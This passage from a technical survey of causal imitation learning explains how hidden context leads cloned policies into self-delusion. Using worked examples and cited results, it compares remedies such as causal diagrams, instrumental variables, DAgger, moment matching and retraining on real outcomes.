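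The recordings may not show whether the drivers chose a side on a whim. Suppose there is an unrecorded pothole on one side of the obstacle, equally often the left and the right, and the drivers know where it is and always avoid it. Half of them pass on the left, half on the right, and nobody hits anything, just as if they had chosen on a whim. But a clone would hit the pothole half the time. Someone has to supply the missing knowledge, for instance as a causal diagram. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) shows how to determine from such a diagram whether imitation can succeed.

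### Early mistakes can be undone

In many tasks the learner starts with less information than the expert but could catch up. Swamy and colleagues define three properties that make this possible.

- Identifiability means that a long enough history reveals whatever about the context matters for choosing well. For each function of situation, action and context that might describe the expert's long-run reward, there must be a function of history and action whose expected value approaches it as the history grows. This has to hold whether the expert or the learner produced the history.
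- Recoverability means that $H$, the expert's maximum loss after a single mistake, is small. On the slot machines it is at most one reward, and at the edge of a cliff it is almost the whole episode.
- Asymptotic realizability means that the context is identifiable and that some policy based on the history has errors that shrink to zero as the episode goes on. Ordinary realizability is more demanding, because it requires the learner to be able to copy the expert from the first step.

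Swamy and colleagues prove that the slot-machine task satisfies the last condition if occasional forced pulls keep the learner trying every arm. Each arm's success rate then settles near its true value, and the arm with the highest rate is the right one as long as the feedback is misleading less than half the time.

On-policy training can take advantage of these properties, because it includes histories that follow the learner's own mistakes and so favours policies that recover.

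Even when a good policy exists, behavioural cloning has to select it during training. On the slot machines, it selects the conditional policy, because that policy predicts the expert's early pulls better. The conditional policy recovers from its own mistakes only if the outcomes of its pulls influence its later choices more than the pulls themselves do.

On-policy training also fails if the properties don't hold. Swamy and colleagues mention contexts that keep changing and affect only a single step, so a longer history gives the learner no more information. Their standard of success also disregards early mistakes in the long run, which suits playing a slot machine better than driving on an icy road, where an early mistake can cause a crash.

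*Feedback in Imitation Learning* sorts imitation problems into three regimes by how badly cloning can fail. The regime depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and on the density ratio $C$, the largest factor by which any situation is more common when the learner acts than in the recordings.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Density ratio | Extra cost of cloning over $T$ steps |
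|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No limit needed | Shrinks to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Finite | At most $TCu\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the recordings, and $u$, much like $H$, is the most that a single deviation from the expert can add to the total cost. For an episode of 1,000 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, the Goldilocks bound is 50 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, $u$ is 1 and $C$ is 5. The bound for the hard regime is 10,000, which guarantees nothing because the episode's total cost can't exceed 1,000. If an expert labeled the learner's own situations, the bound would be 10.

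The prize-or-frog problem shows how an expert's mistakes keep $C$ finite. A perfect expert never finds a frog, while the learner finds a frog half the time, so the density ratio is infinite. An expert who opens the right box 90% of the time finds a frog in 10% of the records, so the ratio is 5. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* speculates that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but it offers no measurements and finds that the standard benchmarks are all in the easy regime.

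Swamy and colleagues use the density ratio to explain why noisier experts are safer to clone: they act more randomly, so their recordings cover more of what a learner might do. The explanation fits the original slot-machine task, where a latched clone's history typically becomes rarer in the recordings by a factor of about 1.5 with each step. After 100 steps, the clone is about $5 \times 10^{16}$ times as likely as the expert to produce that history. For a clone that finds the right arm, the ratio stops growing. But Swamy and colleagues overstate the result when they call a low density ratio sufficient for cloning to match the expert. The theorem only limits how much worse the clone does than the expert to $TCu\varepsilon$, which goes to zero only if $\varepsilon$ does.

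An engineer who estimates the ratio from what the learner sees can also be reassured too early. On the first stretch of the icy road, the clone drives fast as often as the drivers did, so the ratio for its visible behaviour is 1. But it drives fast on ice on 14.8% of first stretches, compared with 2% for the drivers, a ratio of 7.4. The engineer can see the difference only in the outcomes, where fast stretches that end in a skid are 7.4 times as common as in the recordings.

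## What can be recovered from recorded demonstrations alone

Once a learner departs from what the expert did, the recording can't show what would happen next. Switching to another recording may also change the hidden context, as it did with the two boxes. *Shaking the foundations* adds that a model built only from the recorded actions and observations cannot correctly predict the result of an intervention, because that result depends on how the hidden context influences both the actions and the observations.

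Two versions of the prize-or-frog problem produce the same recordings, even though a learner that picks for itself does much worse in one than in the other. In the first version, an expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it 90% of the time. In the second, each box independently has a 90% chance of holding a prize, and the expert picks at random. In both, the expert chooses each box half the time and finds a prize 90% of the time. The learner finds a prize half the time in the first version and 90% of the time in the second.

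More recordings of this kind would never be enough to tell the two versions apart. Any method that uses only recordings therefore has to assume something about how the recordings were produced.

### A causal diagram supplied from outside

The assumption can be a causal diagram of the whole task, including unrecorded variables. Tagor and colleagues credit Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) with a test that uses such a diagram to determine whether a task is imitable. A task is imitable if the recordings determine a policy that uses only the learner's inputs and produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim then extended the test from one action to many in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*.

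The test applies to the paths that connect an action to the outcome, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A path normally carries a correlation, and conditioning on a variable in the middle of the path blocks it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A collider blocks the path unless it is conditioned on.

The extended test, called the sequential π-backdoor criterion, goes through the actions one at a time:

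1. Assume that all later actions already come from the learner's policy, so they depend only on the inputs chosen for them.
2. Check whether the action can still affect the outcome. If it can't, it needs no inputs.
3. If it can, delete the arrows that leave the action, and look for a set of inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.

The learner then clones the expert using only the chosen inputs. This works because, among situations where those inputs are the same, the expert's choice carries no information about hidden factors that affect the outcome. Drawing the action at random from the expert's probabilities for those inputs therefore leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. If some action has no suitable set of inputs, the learner can't be sure from the diagram and recordings alone that any policy will match the expert.

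The prize-or-frog problem and the icy road both fail the test because the back-door path in each contains no variable that the learner can see. The example of drivers who pass an obstacle on a whim satisfies the test if the learner uses the whole history. So for the main examples of self-delusion, the diagram shows that the learner can't match the expert, but not what the learner should do instead.

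### The ant and the compass

The criterion is more useful when the learner has an input it would do better to ignore. In Tagor and colleagues' maze tests, a four-legged robot called the ant has to walk in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass, which the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, and neither the expert nor the learner can observe the wind.

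After deleting the arrows that leave the action, one remaining path is

$$\text{action} \leftarrow \text{orientation} \rightarrow \text{compass} \leftarrow \text{wind} \rightarrow \text{outcome}.$$

The compass is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked as long as the learner ignores the compass. Suppose the learner uses it, and the needle points east. Either the robot is facing east or the wind has moved the needle. If the expert's action suggests that the robot is facing north, it becomes more likely that the wind moved the needle. For a given compass reading, the expert's action is therefore correlated with the wind, even though the expert knows nothing about the wind. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

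Excluding the compass removes one source of bias, but the ant still doesn't pass the full test because its hidden orientation influences both the expert's action and the rest of the robot's state. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge the remaining bias but expect the other inputs to be enough for a good approximation.

They also give a one-step version that does pass and can be solved exactly. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. In the recordings the wind blows on a quarter of trips, so the routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route the robot is facing, which is the sheltered one on two trips in three. The learner's compass shows which route the robot is facing, except in wind, when it shows the other route.

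| Success rate | Wind on 25% of trips, as recorded | Wind on 75% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Exact clone without the compass | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Exact clone with the compass | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Always the likelier action, without the compass | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Always the likelier action, with the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

The exact clone with the compass takes the exposed route on a third of all trips in the recorded weather, the same overall rate as the expert. But it takes that route on 45% of windy trips and 30% of calm ones, whereas the expert takes it equally often in both.

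The example has only one step, so there is no drift, and its probabilities are exact, so more data would not help. Neither would giving some recorded situations more weight in training, which several methods do to protect a clone against unfamiliar situations. Tagor and colleagues prove that in this example all such methods return the policy that follows the compass, because that policy is already the best predictor for every compass reading.

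### Tests in four mazes

Tagor and colleagues then compared learners with and without the misleading sensor, using the ant and a humanoid robot, for which ground tremors disturb a vibration sensor. Besides cloning, they tested three methods in which the learner also acts in the environment during training, without seeing the environment's rewards. GAIL trains the policy to behave indistinguishably from the expert. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own. IQ-Learn estimates long-run values that would explain the expert's choices.

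| Success rate | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Cloning, with the sensor | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Cloning, without it | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| GAIL, with the sensor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAIL, without it | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SQIL, with the sensor | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
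| SQIL, without it | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| IQ-Learn, with the sensor | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| IQ-Learn, without it | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |

Only the cloning rows measure what recordings alone can do. In the ant mazes, excluding the compass raised the clone's success rate from zero to most of the expert's. For the humanoid in the large maze, the difference between 5% and 8% is within the margin of error.

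The zeros come largely from a deliberate change in the distribution of the wind between training and testing. When the wind matched the recordings, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored about as well with the compass as without it, and sometimes better, so a test under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The results are good evidence about relying on a correlation that later changes, but weak evidence about a learner that misreads its own actions, which can fail even when the environment stays the same.

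The strength of the disturbance also matters. When the compass disturbance was reduced to 15% of full strength in the medium ant maze, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn each succeeded about 80% of the time with the compass, close to their results without it. The clone succeeded 47.7% of the time with the compass and 80.6% without it. Tagor and colleagues suggest that the slightly wrong compass led the clone off the recorded paths, and that it couldn't get back because it had never acted during training.

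### What the diagram method assumes

The full criterion is impractical for episodes of 1,000 steps or more because the set of inputs grows with every step. The calculation took more than four hours for 2,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues instead solved the problem for a short window and reused the answer at every step, which took seconds. They used windows of ten steps for the ant and two for the humanoid.

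The paper proves that the shortcut satisfies the full criterion if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence, including chains of shared hidden causes, reaches back further than the window. A gust of wind that outlasts the window would technically violate the second condition. A hidden context that lasts the whole episode, such as ice on the road, violates it completely, and the paper lists persistent hidden goals and slowly drifting conditions among the cases it can't handle.

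A wrong diagram can lead the learner to keep an input it should have dropped. For example, an engineer who forgot the arrow from the wind to the compass would keep the compass. Because a diagram implies that certain variables are independent, the engineer can find some errors by testing for that independence in the recordings. In the junction example, the compass reading should not depend on which side the goal is on.

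But the error that matters here can't be detected from the recordings. Suppose a loose mounting, rather than the wind, turns the needle on a quarter of trips. Every combination of goal, compass reading and action is then exactly as common as before, but a clone that uses the compass now does as well as the expert. The two cases differ only in whether the needle's disturbance is related to the weather, which the recordings don't include.

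### Long recordings of a fixed context

The two versions of the prize-or-frog problem can be told apart if each recording contains many choices with the same arrangement of boxes. If there is one prize and one frog, then in every recording one box always holds the prize and the other never does. If each box is refilled at random before every choice, each box holds a prize 90% of the time in every recording.

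Vuorio and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that, within each recording, the context stays fixed and every action occurs infinitely often in every situation. Infinitely many such recordings determine the interventional policy, even if nobody observes the context or knows how many contexts there are.

The proof treats each recording as a sample of one context. From recording $i$ alone, the learner counts how often each observation follows each situation and action, which gives $\hat T_i$. It also counts how often the expert takes each action in each situation, which gives $\hat\pi_i$. When the learner later acts for itself, it weights the recordings by how well their outcomes match its own experience, and then averages what the expert did in them:

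$$w_i(h_t) \propto \prod_{j<t} \hat T_i(s_{j+1}\mid s_j,a_j), \qquad \hat\pi_{\text{int}}(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_t)\,\hat\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The weights leave out how often the expert took the learner's actions, so the learner's own choices don't count as evidence. On the slot machines, after a failed pull of arm 3, recordings in which arm 3 usually succeeds get a third as much weight as the others. Their share of the total weight falls from 1/5 to 1/13, which matches the interventional posterior.

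The slot-machine expert pulls every arm, so long recordings cover every action. A perfect expert's recordings would leave some actions out, so requiring full coverage excludes the most competent experts. This requirement also excludes tasks where a mistake ends the episode, and it can't be met literally when cameras and sensors never produce exactly the same reading twice.

Even when the expert tries every arm, a recording of ordinary length can be too short to estimate each arm's chance of success reliably. In 100 pulls, the expert pulls a given wrong arm about ten times. There is roughly a 6% chance that all ten pulls fail, in which case the arm's estimated chance of success would be zero. If the learner later succeeded on that arm, it would rule out that recording entirely. Vuorio and colleagues say that without the coverage condition, a learner can generally learn only an approximation.

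Vuorio and colleagues describe a more practical version that pools the recordings. One neural network infers a context from each complete recording, while others learn how the environment and the expert behave in that context. The learned model of the environment then generates artificial episodes in which the actions don't depend on the context. A second inference network trains on these episodes, so it learns to infer the context from outcomes alone. The researchers consider this a harder learning problem than the one in their main experiments, where the learner can explore the real environment.

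Missing coverage is easy to detect, because an engineer can count the actions in each recording. A context that changes during an episode is harder to detect. If it changes slowly, the skid rates will differ between early and late parts of the same recording. But if ice comes and goes independently on every stretch of road, every long recording will show the misleading skid rates from the icy-road example, 6.9% on slow stretches and 0.8% on fast ones. The method then mistakes these rates for the effects of speed. An engineer can't detect this error from the recordings, because a road with no hidden context and those true skid rates would produce the same data.

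### Noise that disturbs the actions for a while

Some confounders are hidden from the expert too. Suppose a gust pushes a car sideways and drags the steering wheel in the same direction, while the driver steers back by half a degree for every metre the car is off centre. There are four equally common cases, with positive numbers meaning right.

| Offset before the gust (m) | Push from the gust (m) | Offset now (m) | Recorded steering (degrees) |
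|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The recorded steering averages zero at every current offset, so a clone that predicts steering from the current offset alone would learn never to steer. If it also had the earlier offset, it could infer the gust and predict every action perfectly, but it would imitate the gust's pull on the wheel along with the driver's correction.

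The learner can instead recover the driver's rule by using the earlier offset to group the recordings. When the car started 1 m to the right, its offset now averages +1 m and the steering averages −0.5 degrees. When it started 1 m to the left, the averages are −1 m and +0.5 degrees. The average steering therefore changes by −1 degree when the average offset changes by 2 m, which gives the driver's true response of −0.5 degrees per metre. The gusts cancel out within each group because they are unrelated to where the car started.

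A variable used in this way is an instrumental variable, and it has to meet three conditions. The earlier offset must be unrelated to the gust, help determine the current offset, and influence the steering only through the current offset. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives an example from economics. Holidays raise both the price of airline tickets and the number sold, so higher prices can appear to attract buyers in sales records. Fuel costs affect ticket prices but not the demand for travel, so price changes caused by fuel costs show how buyers respond to price.

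*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy et al., 2022) applied this method to imitation. Shao and colleagues describe the noise as affecting the recorded actions without directly changing how the environment responds. Because the noise lasts for several steps, it is correlated both with the current action and with the situation that earlier actions produced.

Shao and colleagues allow the noise to affect the environment directly, and they add a hidden context that the expert can see. In their airline example, the experts who set profit margins know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know, then shift the actual prices. The recorded action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t, c_t) + u_t$, where $u_t$ is noise with an average of zero. The best a learner can do, on their account, is to predict the expert's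 intended action from the history:

$$\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,c_t)\mid h_t].$$

Cloning learns $\pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t\mid h_t]$ instead, and the second term is a bias, because the recent history contains clues about the noise. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise $k$ steps earlier, so the history up to step $t-k$ contains no clues about $u_t$. Averaged over everything that can follow that older history, the noise disappears, which leaves the equation

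$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Their algorithm first learns to predict the current history and action from the older history, then trains a policy on the predictions to satisfy the equation as closely as possible.

Three quantities determine how far the result can fall short of the expert. The first is the remaining error in solving the equation, which more data can reduce. The second is the strength of the instrument, which falls as $k$ grows. If only a tenth of the earlier offset carried over to the present, the same error in the average steering would cause ten times as much error in the estimated response as it would if the whole offset carried over. The third is how much of the expert's private knowledge the history leaves undetermined, which more data does not change.

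Shao and colleagues' framework doesn't remove self-delusion, although they present it as a solution to both kinds of hidden variable. The target $\pi_h$ conditions on a history that includes past actions, and its probabilities come from the expert's recordings, so it treats those actions as evidence about the context. Without noise, $\pi_h$ is exactly what behavioural cloning learns. On the slot machines, a learner that reached this target would still latch.

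The method gives wrong answers if the noise lasts longer than assumed. Suppose the wind was already blowing earlier, so that a car that started 1 m to the right now gets an average push of 0.5 m to the right. Its current offset then averages 1.5 m and its steering −0.25 degrees, so the estimated response is −0.17 instead of −0.5. An engineer can compare estimates based on older and older history. If they clearly disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can agree and still all be biased if the wind never changes direction. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action. Without that assumption, according to Shao and colleagues, the recordings can at best put limits on the expert's response.

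### Two imperfect traces of a changing context

Sometimes the recordings contain a poor measurement of the hidden context. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who adjusts to the grip of the road, which changes over time. The learner sees only rough signs of grip, such as wheel slip or temperature.

They aim for a policy that depends only on the current situation. For each situation $s$, it takes the action that the expert would take most often if someone had put the car in that situation from outside:

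$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_c P(c)\,P(a\mid s,c).$$

The formula uses the overall probability of each context, because putting the car in a situation gives no information about the road. Suppose, as in the icy-road example, that the road is slippery 20% of the time. A driver who is going slowly brakes early with probability 0.9 if it is slippery and 0.1 if it isn't. The formula gives early braking a probability of 26%, so the policy doesn't brake early. A clone that sees only the current speed would brake early, because in the recordings a slow car usually means a slippery road.

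The learner can calculate the 26% without knowing when the road was slippery by using two imperfect indicators of grip. One is a sensor that reports slipping 80% of the time on a slippery road and 20% of the time otherwise, though the learner doesn't know these rates. The other is the car's speed a moment earlier. Suppose that when the car is slow, the road is slippery 90% of the time if the car was also slow a moment earlier and 50% of the time if it was fast.

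| Moments | Sensor reports slipping | Slow driver brakes early |
|---|---|---|
| Slow now and slow before | 74% | 82% |
| Slow now but fast before | 50% | 50% |
| All moments, at any speed | 32% | 26%, by extending the line |

Both percentages in each row depend on how often the road is slippery, and both change in a straight line as that share changes. They therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The first two rows come from the recordings and fix the line. The recordings also give the sensor's overall rate of 32%, and at that point the line gives 26%. The learner never has to find out how accurate the sensor is or which moments were slippery. (Real tasks have more than two contexts and need more informative measurements, but the principle is the same.)

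The method relies on two independence assumptions. The earlier speed must affect the braking only through the current speed and the grip, and the sensor's reading can depend on the grip but not on the car's speed. Suppose the second assumption is false and the sensor reports slipping 10 percentage points more often after fast driving. If the car drives fast 74% of the time, the line gives about 3% instead of 26%, and the table shows no sign of the error. Dividing the earlier speeds into three groups would help check the assumptions, because all three points should lie on one line. If they don't, the sensor may depend on speed, or there may be more than two levels of grip.

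Bo and Ghassami tested their method on partly simulated hospital data and report that it handled changes between training and use better than cloning did. Recalibrating the sensor does not change their target, but a clone that uses the sensor has to learn its new error rates.

This policy can't latch, because it ignores its own past actions, but it also ignores what happened after them. In the example, a slow car would never brake early, even after a dozen skids on the same icy road. The interventional policy would learn from those skids, but the proxy method isn't designed to recover that policy.

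## Correcting the error by acting and asking

A learner that can act during training sees the outcomes of actions chosen without knowledge of the hidden context. Suppose a learner pulls arms at random in thousands of practice episodes on the slot machines. Among the episodes where its first pull was arm 3 and failed, arm 3 is the right arm in one out of 13, compared with one in three in the expert's recordings. The practice episodes give the learner the frequencies it needs, but they don't show what the expert would have done next. The methods below get that information in different ways.

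| Method | Does the learner act during training? | What it needs from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | No | The expert's policy for every context |
| Counterfactual teaching | Yes | An answer at every step of the learner's episodes |
| Moment matching | Yes | Recordings |
| Inferring the context from exploration | Yes | Recordings |
| Retraining on real outcomes | Yes | Recordings |
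| Asking when models disagree | Yes | Taking over now and then, for as long as the learner runs |

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling requires the most knowledge in advance. The designer must know the possible contexts, how probable each one is, how the environment behaves in each, and what the expert would do in each. The learner then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a context at random from its current beliefs.
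2. Take an action as the expert would in that context.
3. Observe the outcome and update the beliefs on it, without counting the choice of action as evidence.

This is Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule, and it follows the interventional policy exactly. Because the learner draws one context, it also doesn't have to average over all of them, which can be too much to compute. The procedure is a form of Thompson sampling, a long-established method of picking a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acting as if it were true. *Shaking the foundations* notes that Thompson sampling follows here from treating one's own actions as interventions, rather than being adopted as a rule of thumb.

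The learner still starts without the expert's information. On the slot machines, it pulls the right arm 20% of the time on the first step and about 22% on the second, while the expert pulls it 60% of the time from the start. According to *Shaking the foundations*, the learner converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

A learner that follows the interventional policy may take longer than necessary to identify the context, because it never does anything just to find out more. Suppose a brief test of the brakes would show whether the road is icy. A driver who has heard the forecast has no reason to do this test on any road, so a learner that always does what some informed driver would do never does it either. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that identifying the context as fast as possible may require active exploration. The limit applies to every method that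 aims for the interventional policy.

### Counterfactual teaching and DAgger

Designers rarely have the expert's policy written down for every context. Counterfactual teaching, which *Shaking the foundations* proposes, trains a network with a memory from the expert's answers instead. Each training episode starts with a new context, which the expert sees and the learner doesn't. Every step then goes as follows:

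1. The learner predicts the expert's next action and draws its own action from the predicted probabilities.
2. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the log-loss scores the learner's prediction against this answer.
3. The trainer discards the answer. The environment responds to the learner's action, and only that action and its outcome enter the history.

It is essential to keep the expert's answers out of the learner's history. The answers are evidence about the context, so a learner that could see them would come to rely on evidence that it won't have later.

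This works because the learner chose its actions without seeing the context. Among training episodes that share a history, only the outcomes therefore change how common each context is. The frequencies of the expert's answers then match the interventional policy, and a flexible enough network that minimises the log-loss converges to that policy without having to represent the contexts explicitly. After a failed first pull of arm 3, for example, the expert names arm 3 in 14% of the training episodes with that history, so the network learns to repeat it 14% of the time, whereas a behavioural clone learns to repeat it 27% of the time.

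The procedure closely resembles DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. DAgger also lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and adds the answers to a growing dataset. It was meant to reduce drift by showing the learner how to recover from situations that the expert would never have got into. *Shaking the foundations* points out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When the context is hidden, however, even a learner that predicts the expert perfectly needs the expert's answers, because they show it how to interpret a history that contains its own actions.

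The difference in purpose affects what to do with the original demonstrations. DAgger usually starts from ordinary demonstrations and keeps them in the dataset. With a hidden context, the same history can then occur in both the expert's and the learner's episodes with different correct predictions. If half of the slot-machine episodes come from the expert and half from a learner, the network learns to repeat arm 3 after a failed pull 19% of the time. If only a tenth come from the expert, it learns to do so about 15% of the time. Collecting more of the learner's own episodes therefore reduces the error, and leaving out the demonstrations removes it.

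Vuorio and colleagues tested DAgger on their lunar lander task, where the controls may be swapped, and on two simulated robots. On all three tasks, DAgger quickly approached the performance of a clone that could see the hidden context. They caution that DAgger also reduces drift, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing self-delusion.

The main drawback is the demand on the expert's time. The expert must know the context of every practice episode and say what it would do in situations it did not create. A simulated expert can do this millions of times, but a human driver would have to say how they would steer while the car steers itself somewhere else. The car would also have to practise on real ice before it had learned to drive on it.

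### Matching the expert's results

Swamy and colleagues analyse methods that need access to the environment but don't need to query the expert. The learner practises until its results resemble those in the recordings. On the slot machines, the expert's pulls succeed 55% of the time, while those of a clone that settles on a random arm succeed 35% of the time on average. A learner that pulls the right arm with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $0.25 + 0.5p$. It can therefore match the expert's success rate only by pulling the right arm 60% of the time, as the expert does.

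The success rate is an example of a moment, an average of some quantity over many episodes. In most tasks nobody knows which moments matter, so moment matching sets up a game between two players. One player looks for the function $f$ on which the learner and the expert differ most. The other changes the policy $\pi$ to reduce the difference

$$U(\pi, f) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(h_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(h_t,a_t)\Big]\right).$$

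The first average, which behavioural cloning never measures, comes from episodes in which the learner acts, so it includes the consequences of the learner's choices. The second comes from the recordings.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the players solve this game to within $\epsilon$, the learner's average reward per step in very long episodes is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The guarantee requires asymptotic realizability, which means the history must eventually contain enough information for the learner to act like the expert. For the slot machines, they prove that a single suitable moment is enough.

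The practical evidence is weaker than the theory. Swamy and colleagues' experiments used exact Bayesian posteriors and DAgger, so they support on-policy learning in general but do not test whether moment matching works without an expert to query.

Vuorio and colleagues tested one moment-matching method, GAIL, on their confounded tasks. They gave it a memory and four times as much data per training step as the other methods, to make its training more stable. It beat plain cloning on the lunar lander but did worse on both robots. It never learned to behave like the expert on the slot machines.

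Vuorio and colleagues attribute the slot-machine result to the way GAIL trains. At any point in training, GAIL has a reward function that scores how expert-like each action seems, and it trains the policy to maximise that reward. Always pulling the best-scoring arm then earns at least as much reward as spreading the pulls across arms, which is what this expert does. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the players have solved the game and doesn't cover how hard that is. But Vuorio and colleagues tested only one implementation of GAIL, as a competitor to their own method.

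### Inferring the context from the learner's own exploration

Vuorio and colleagues' method also uses recordings and access to the environment, but it replaces the two-player game with ordinary prediction. It trains three networks. An inference network $q$ turns a history into a belief about the context, a dynamics network $p$ predicts the next observation in a given context, and a policy network chooses actions in a given context. The networks learn a numerical code for the contexts, written $\hat c$ below, so nobody has to specify the contexts.

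Training alternates between four steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment with its current policy and records what happens.
2. The inference and dynamics networks train on these episodes.
3. The inference network estimates the context of each expert demonstration.
4. The policy network trains by behavioural cloning, with the estimated context as an additional input.

In the second step, the two networks maximise

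$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat c \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D\big(q(\hat c \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\hat c \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term is high when the inferred context helps to predict the next observation. The second term penalises the inference network for changing its belief more than the latest observation justifies, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This method is variational inference, which trains a network to approximate a posterior that is too hard to calculate exactly.

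The inference network receives the learner's actions as input, but in these episodes the actions contain no hidden information about the context, so the network can only learn to infer the context from outcomes. When it later processes the expert's demonstrations, it uses only what followed the expert's actions, not what the choice of those actions would reveal.

On the slot machines, the trained learner closely matched the interventional policy, both on the expert's histories and when it acted itself, but it needed more training than the plain clone. On the lunar lander and the two robots, it clearly outperformed plain cloning and GAIL. It matched DAgger on two of these three tasks and came close on the third, in which a four-legged robot had to run to a hidden goal with only a noisy indicator of the direction. The robot could start off in the wrong direction, and Vuorio and colleagues suggest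 that DAgger had an advantage because the expert showed it how to recover.

For these three tasks, they changed the third step to estimate the context at each moment from the history so far, rather than from a whole demonstration. This worked better, but in principle it could reintroduce self-delusion. On the slot machines, the estimate after one failed pull would reveal which arm the expert had pulled. A policy network trained on such estimates could learn to repeat that arm 27% of the time, just as a plain clone does. The strong results suggest the effect was small on these three tasks, though the experiments don't measure it.

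The method doesn't fix drift, because it still learns the expert's behaviour only from situations the expert reached. Vuorio and colleagues also did not try to minimise how much practice the method needs, which would matter for a real robot.

### Retraining on real outcomes

A simpler approach is to let a trained model act, record what happens, and train it again on those episodes. Douglas and colleagues prove that this corrects the model's predictions about its own actions. In these episodes, the model's actions don't depend on the context, so counting how often each outcome $o$ follows an action $a$ gives $P(o \mid do(a))$, which the demonstrations couldn't determine. The outcomes must come from the environment, because training on outcomes the model predicted only confirms its mistakes.

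Correct predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices. After retraining on the prize-or-frog problem, the model predicts that it will find a prize half the time instead of every time. It still finds a prize half the time, and no learner without the expert's knowledge could do better.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all the switches match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five are random. The expert knows the whole code and flips only the switches that are wrong. A small language-model-style network trained on the expert's games can therefore learn the ten fixed positions but not the other five. It also learns that the lock opens once the expert has flipped the last wrong switch.

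When the network plays, it guesses the five random positions and then predicts that the lock will open. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probability of success and the true probability. A network that gave success a probability of 1 when the true probability was 1/4 would score $\ln 4$, or 1.386.

They then had the network play, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained it on the labelled games. When it played afterwards, they gave it the "success" label at the start of the game so that it would predict the moves of a successful player.

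| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert's games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not measured | 0.05% |

The fall in the delusion measure is strong evidence that retraining corrected most of the network's false confidence. The change in accuracy is too small to show that the network played better. The published percentages fit 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, and if that was the sample, the difference could easily be due to chance.

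The network also shows little sign of having learned to search for the code. A player that sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations, which gives a 19% chance of success. The network succeeded less often than that both before and after retraining. Setting the known switches takes five flips on average, so a player that used the rest of a 15-flip game to try new combinations could try 11 on average and succeed 34% of the time.

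One likely reason is that the second dataset contained only games played by the first network, which rarely tried again after its first guess. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on successful games eventually leads to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the player sees the full state of the game and that the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

The third row of the table shows the value of the demonstrations. Random flipping for 15 turns tries at most 16 of the 32,768 possible settings, which gives a success rate of about 0.05%. Training on random games did no better. The expert's games taught the network the ten fixed positions but misled it about the other five, and retraining for the same number of steps then corrected most of those errors. Douglas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning language models on their own outputs may help for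 the same reason.

### Asking only when plausible models disagree

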